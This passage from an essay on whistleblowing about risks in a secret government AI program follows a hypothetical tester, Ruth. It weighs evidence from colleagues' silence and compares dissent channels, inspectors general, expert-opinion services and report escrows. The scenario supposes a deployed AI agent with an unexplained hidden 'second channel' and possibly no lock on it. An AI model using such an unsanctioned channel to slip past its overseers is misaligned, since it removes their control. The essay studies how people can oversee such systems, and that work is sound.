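The higher standard also depends on 20 people being able to see the problem. If Ruth is the only one who has seen the fault, raising her standard this far would cut the chance of a warning from 50% to 12%. Compartmentalization often means that very few people know any particular fact, so she should find out how many others have seen evidence like hers before she adjusts much for the curse.

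### What colleagues' silence shows

Ruth may take some comfort from her colleagues' silence. Suppose she is 50% sure that the program is reckless, and each of 20 colleagues has a 10% chance of speaking up if it is reckless and a 2% chance if it is sound. The chance that all of them stay silent is then about 12% if the program is reckless and 67% if it is sound. Their silence should therefore lower her credence to about 15%, even though each person would probably have kept quiet in either case.

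If fear reduces the two figures to 2% and 1%, the chance that everyone stays silent is 67% in a reckless program and 82% in a sound one, so her credence should fall only to about 45%.

She also learns nothing from the silence of people who couldn't have seen the problem. If only three of the 20 have worked with the agent, and fear isn't a factor, her credence should fall from 50% to about 44%. And she may not hear about everyone who has spoken up, because a colleague could have gone to an inspector general in confidence.

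People may also keep quiet because they are waiting for one another to speak. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive who leaked evidence of the company's misconduct, admits that he waited many months for worried colleagues to come forward first, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. If several people in an office are doing this, the office's silence doesn't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. If there is a 30% chance that something keeps everyone quiet whether the program is reckless or sound, then with the original 10% and 2% figures, universal silence would lower Ruth's credence only to about 33%.

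Even people who agree with a complaint may not act on it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner writes that nearly all the senior people he asked to act on military AI declined. He says that Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, agreed on stage at a conference to push his organization for a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion. Turner says Russell also promised to poll the organization's members, but that neither the statement nor the poll appeared. This is Turner's account, and there may have been good reasons for the delay. But someone counting public statements could easily mistake such silence for disagreement.

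Governments would face the same difficulty if they relied on whistleblowers to check whether a rival was keeping an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers programs that would let staff report violations confidentially. Such programs have precedents and need no new technology, but it's unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If a hidden project had a small and devoted staff, the absence of reports would be very little evidence that the rival was complying.

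### Objecting inside the program

Ruth could learn more from someone who can see both her logs and the parts of the program she can't. Several US agencies have a "dissent channel", through which staff can formally disagree with a policy or technical decision and have people outside their chain of command also consider the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes one for a government-run project to build AGI.

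She distinguishes channels that only report dissent from those meant to resolve it. Reporting ensures that leaders hear an objection but hardly obliges them to answer. In a resolution channel, someone has to examine the dispute and try to settle it, which suits technical questions such as where Ruth's second channel leads. She bases this kind of channel on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions, in which a panel of three reviews each case. Ideally, the panel members should be experts from outside the objector's chain of command.

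In the AGI project, members of an internal audit team could sit on the panel. A surrogate could speak for the objector, who would stay anonymous and could appeal if the panel didn't adequately address the concern. The channel would be open to contractors, although some existing channels exclude them.

Ruth already has enough evidence to use such a channel. She would need to describe the three failures and explain why they matter, but she wouldn't have to show that the leaders had no good reason for taking the risk. A panel with access to the other compartments might discover a lock, or find that nobody had ever checked for one. The panel might not be able to tell her the details, but in a secret program even a reasoned assurance that the problem had been fixed would be useful, especially from people who don't depend on the deployment date.

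The surrogate wouldn't hide Ruth's identity very well, since only a few testers could have written her report. Retaliation has happened even at agencies that forbid it, and fear of it has often kept people from using these channels. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that, according to the Office of Special Counsel, it is "untested" whether existing whistleblower law covers them, so she wants Congress to consider protecting them explicitly.

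A panel can have a conflict of interest too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticizes OpenAI for running its whistleblower channels through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. An audit team inside an AGI project would have less of a conflict, but it would still belong to the project. If the project's leaders could decide the auditors' promotions, Ruth should give less weight to the team's reassurance.

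Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and suggests that any technical worker, however junior, should be able to halt a training run at once if they suspect extreme, imminent danger. She compares this to the cord that anyone on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. The worker would contact a designated person, who would pause the run. The worker might then have to justify the pause to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would make the final decision.

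This would deliberately give any one worker the power to stop everyone else's work, which is another form of the unilateralist's curse. If each of 200 workers had a 5% chance of halting a run needlessly each year, the project could expect ten needless halts a year. But if each halt lasted an hour, the project would lose only ten hours a year, which is worth it to catch a real emergency. Workers can therefore pause a run even when they have very little confidence that something is wrong, as long as somebody reviews the pause quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the power. A more cautious version would let workers only request a pause, though the review might then come too late.

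This exact power wouldn't help Ruth, because her problem is deployment, not training. It might help to have a similar right to postpone installing her agent for a day while someone traced the second channel.

### Inspectors general and legislators

An inspector general is further from the people who run the program than an internal panel is, and can demand records from the department. To report with legal protection, Ruth only needs to reasonably believe there is a danger. Investigators with security clearances could find out about the lock and what the leaders knew when they approved the agent.

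She may hear little of what they find, but she could learn something even from a letter saying only that they have closed the case. If they close cases about sound programs much more often than cases about reckless ones, the letter should make her less confident that the program is dangerous. If they close nearly every case for lack of staff, she would learn almost nothing from the letter.

Inspectors general can recommend changes but usually can't order them. The defense secretary can, on national security grounds, stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, including operational plans, but the inspector general must then notify Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the eight who had sued.

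Legislators with access to secrets, such as members of the intelligence and armed services committees, can question officials behind closed doors and try to withhold funding. They may also care about an objection that no rule covers, such as whether the military should be using an agent like this at all. Ruth wouldn't need proof to persuade one of them to ask a question.

But a legislator may know too little to judge the answer. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff. He kept a copy in a secure room, and the public learned of the letter only after newspapers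 exposed the program in December 2005.

Rockefeller had more authority than almost anyone Ruth could approach, but he lacked the expertise to use it. Ruth has some of that expertise, so her report could help a legislator ask better questions. But if secrecy rules bar the legislator from discussing it with technical staff, officials could give a reassuring answer that nobody on the committee would know how to check.

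### An expert opinion without the secrets

Some worried insiders don't know whether they have anything worth reporting. Unlike most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, someone like Ruth may first want to know whether what she has seen is unusual. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a service for AI workers in this position who want an expert's view without revealing anything confidential.

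An insider can anonymously submit a question to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), leaving out sensitive information. Together they choose independent experts, and AIWI passes on the question and returns the answers. If the insider is still worried, AIWI helps them find specialized legal advice and, if necessary, money to pay for it. AIWI hopes the experts' answers will resolve some concerns, and says that most insiders seek support far too late.

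The service doesn't require any evidence, but the experts have no access to the program. Ruth couldn't lawfully send them classified test results or a description of the second channel, so they couldn't tell her whether the agent was safe.

Outside advisers who know nothing about a program might still help someone working in it interpret what she has seen. A missing safety review, for example, is much stronger evidence of recklessness if sound programs rarely hide their reviews from testers. An adviser who had worked on several classified projects might be able to tell her how common that is without revealing any secrets.

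An answer to a general question may also mislead the insider. An expert could rightly tell her that a few failures are normal in early tests, without knowing that her agent is about to be deployed. The insider also helps to choose the experts, and she might prefer people known for their warnings if she is anxious, or skeptics if she wants an excuse to do nothing.

### Reports that wait for a match

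An escrow deals more directly with insiders who are waiting for someone else to go first. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose that people deposit an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if someone else makes a matching one. They compare reluctant accusers to hungry penguins at the edge of the ice, none of which wants to be the first to dive for fish because there may be a killer whale in the water.

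Their main example is sexual harassment at a university, and they also discuss whistleblowing and "suspicion escrows" for people who aren't sure what they have seen. Because a depositor doesn't know whether anyone else has reported the same thing, a second report is less likely to be a copy of the first, although two people could still conspire.

Ayres and Unkovic used a simple simulation to estimate the effect of an escrow for harassment complaints. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly without an escrow, and that the escrow would pass on complaints once it held two about the same person. The escrow raised the chance of an investigation into a harasser from 27.3% to 31.2%. But about 74% of the deposits were never matched, and that share rose to about 97% when the escrow required three complaints.

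When 70% of victims would have complained directly anyway, the escrow slightly lowered the chance of an investigation, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some of them left their allegations in the escrow instead. These results show that an escrow can raise or lower the chance of an investigation, but not how large the effect would be in practice. The inputs were guesses based partly on informal conversations with professors and students, and the model left out false complaints.

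Those false complaints matter a great deal for the unilateralist's curse. Suppose again that each of 20 insiders independently has a 10% chance of reporting a reckless program and a 2% chance of reporting a sound one. The table shows how often an escrow would receive enough reports to release them.

| Reports needed | Sound program | Reckless program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 61% |
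| 3 | 0.7% | 32% |

Requiring two reports instead of one prevents most of the false alarms but also misses more reckless programs. If Ruth thought there was a 20% chance that the program was reckless, learning that at least one person had reported it should raise her estimate to about 40%, and learning that at least two had should raise it to about 72%. An escrow might also persuade frightened people to report, in which case it would miss fewer reckless programs than the table shows. But two reports based on the same three test runs would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

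The nonprofit Psst already runs an escrow for technology and government workers. TIME reported that it opened this online "safe" on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Depositors can ask to speak with a lawyer immediately or ask Psst's lawyers to wait until someone with a similar concern comes forward. If both people agree, Psst puts them in touch. Psst says the safe is particularly for information about AI or unethical corporate practices.

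The operator of such an escrow has to verify that depositors work where they say they do, or one outsider could invent both reports. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML), describes the lab's design for a system that first verifies that the person is an insider, then keeps the report encrypted until enough others match its company and subject. But verifying depositors can expose them. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* therefore sets the goal of letting depositors prove where they work while revealing as little else as possible.

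Psst can't do much about Ruth's worry. AIWI tells people not to include classified government information in their first message to Psst, so she couldn't describe the fault there. She could ask Psst's lawyers about her rights, but she couldn't use Psst to find out whether someone in another compartment had noticed the same fault.

A government could run an escrow inside its own classified system, perhaps through an inspector general. Staff might reasonably distrust it, since the state whose program they were questioning would hold their names. Ayres and Unkovic recommend letting people turn a deposit into an ordinary report at any time. Staff would need that option here too, because otherwise a danger could go unreported while they waited for a second witness who may not exist.

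Matching reports would be harder than in a harassment case, where two people can name the same professor. Ruth would report a second channel, while an engineer elsewhere might report that a manager had canceled work on a lock. Their complaints would seem unrelated, and they might not know that both concerned the same agent. To connect them, the escrow would need someone with access to both compartments to read every report as it arrived, before any match. That person would soon have a list of the program's suspected weaknesses, which would be useful to a foreign spy.
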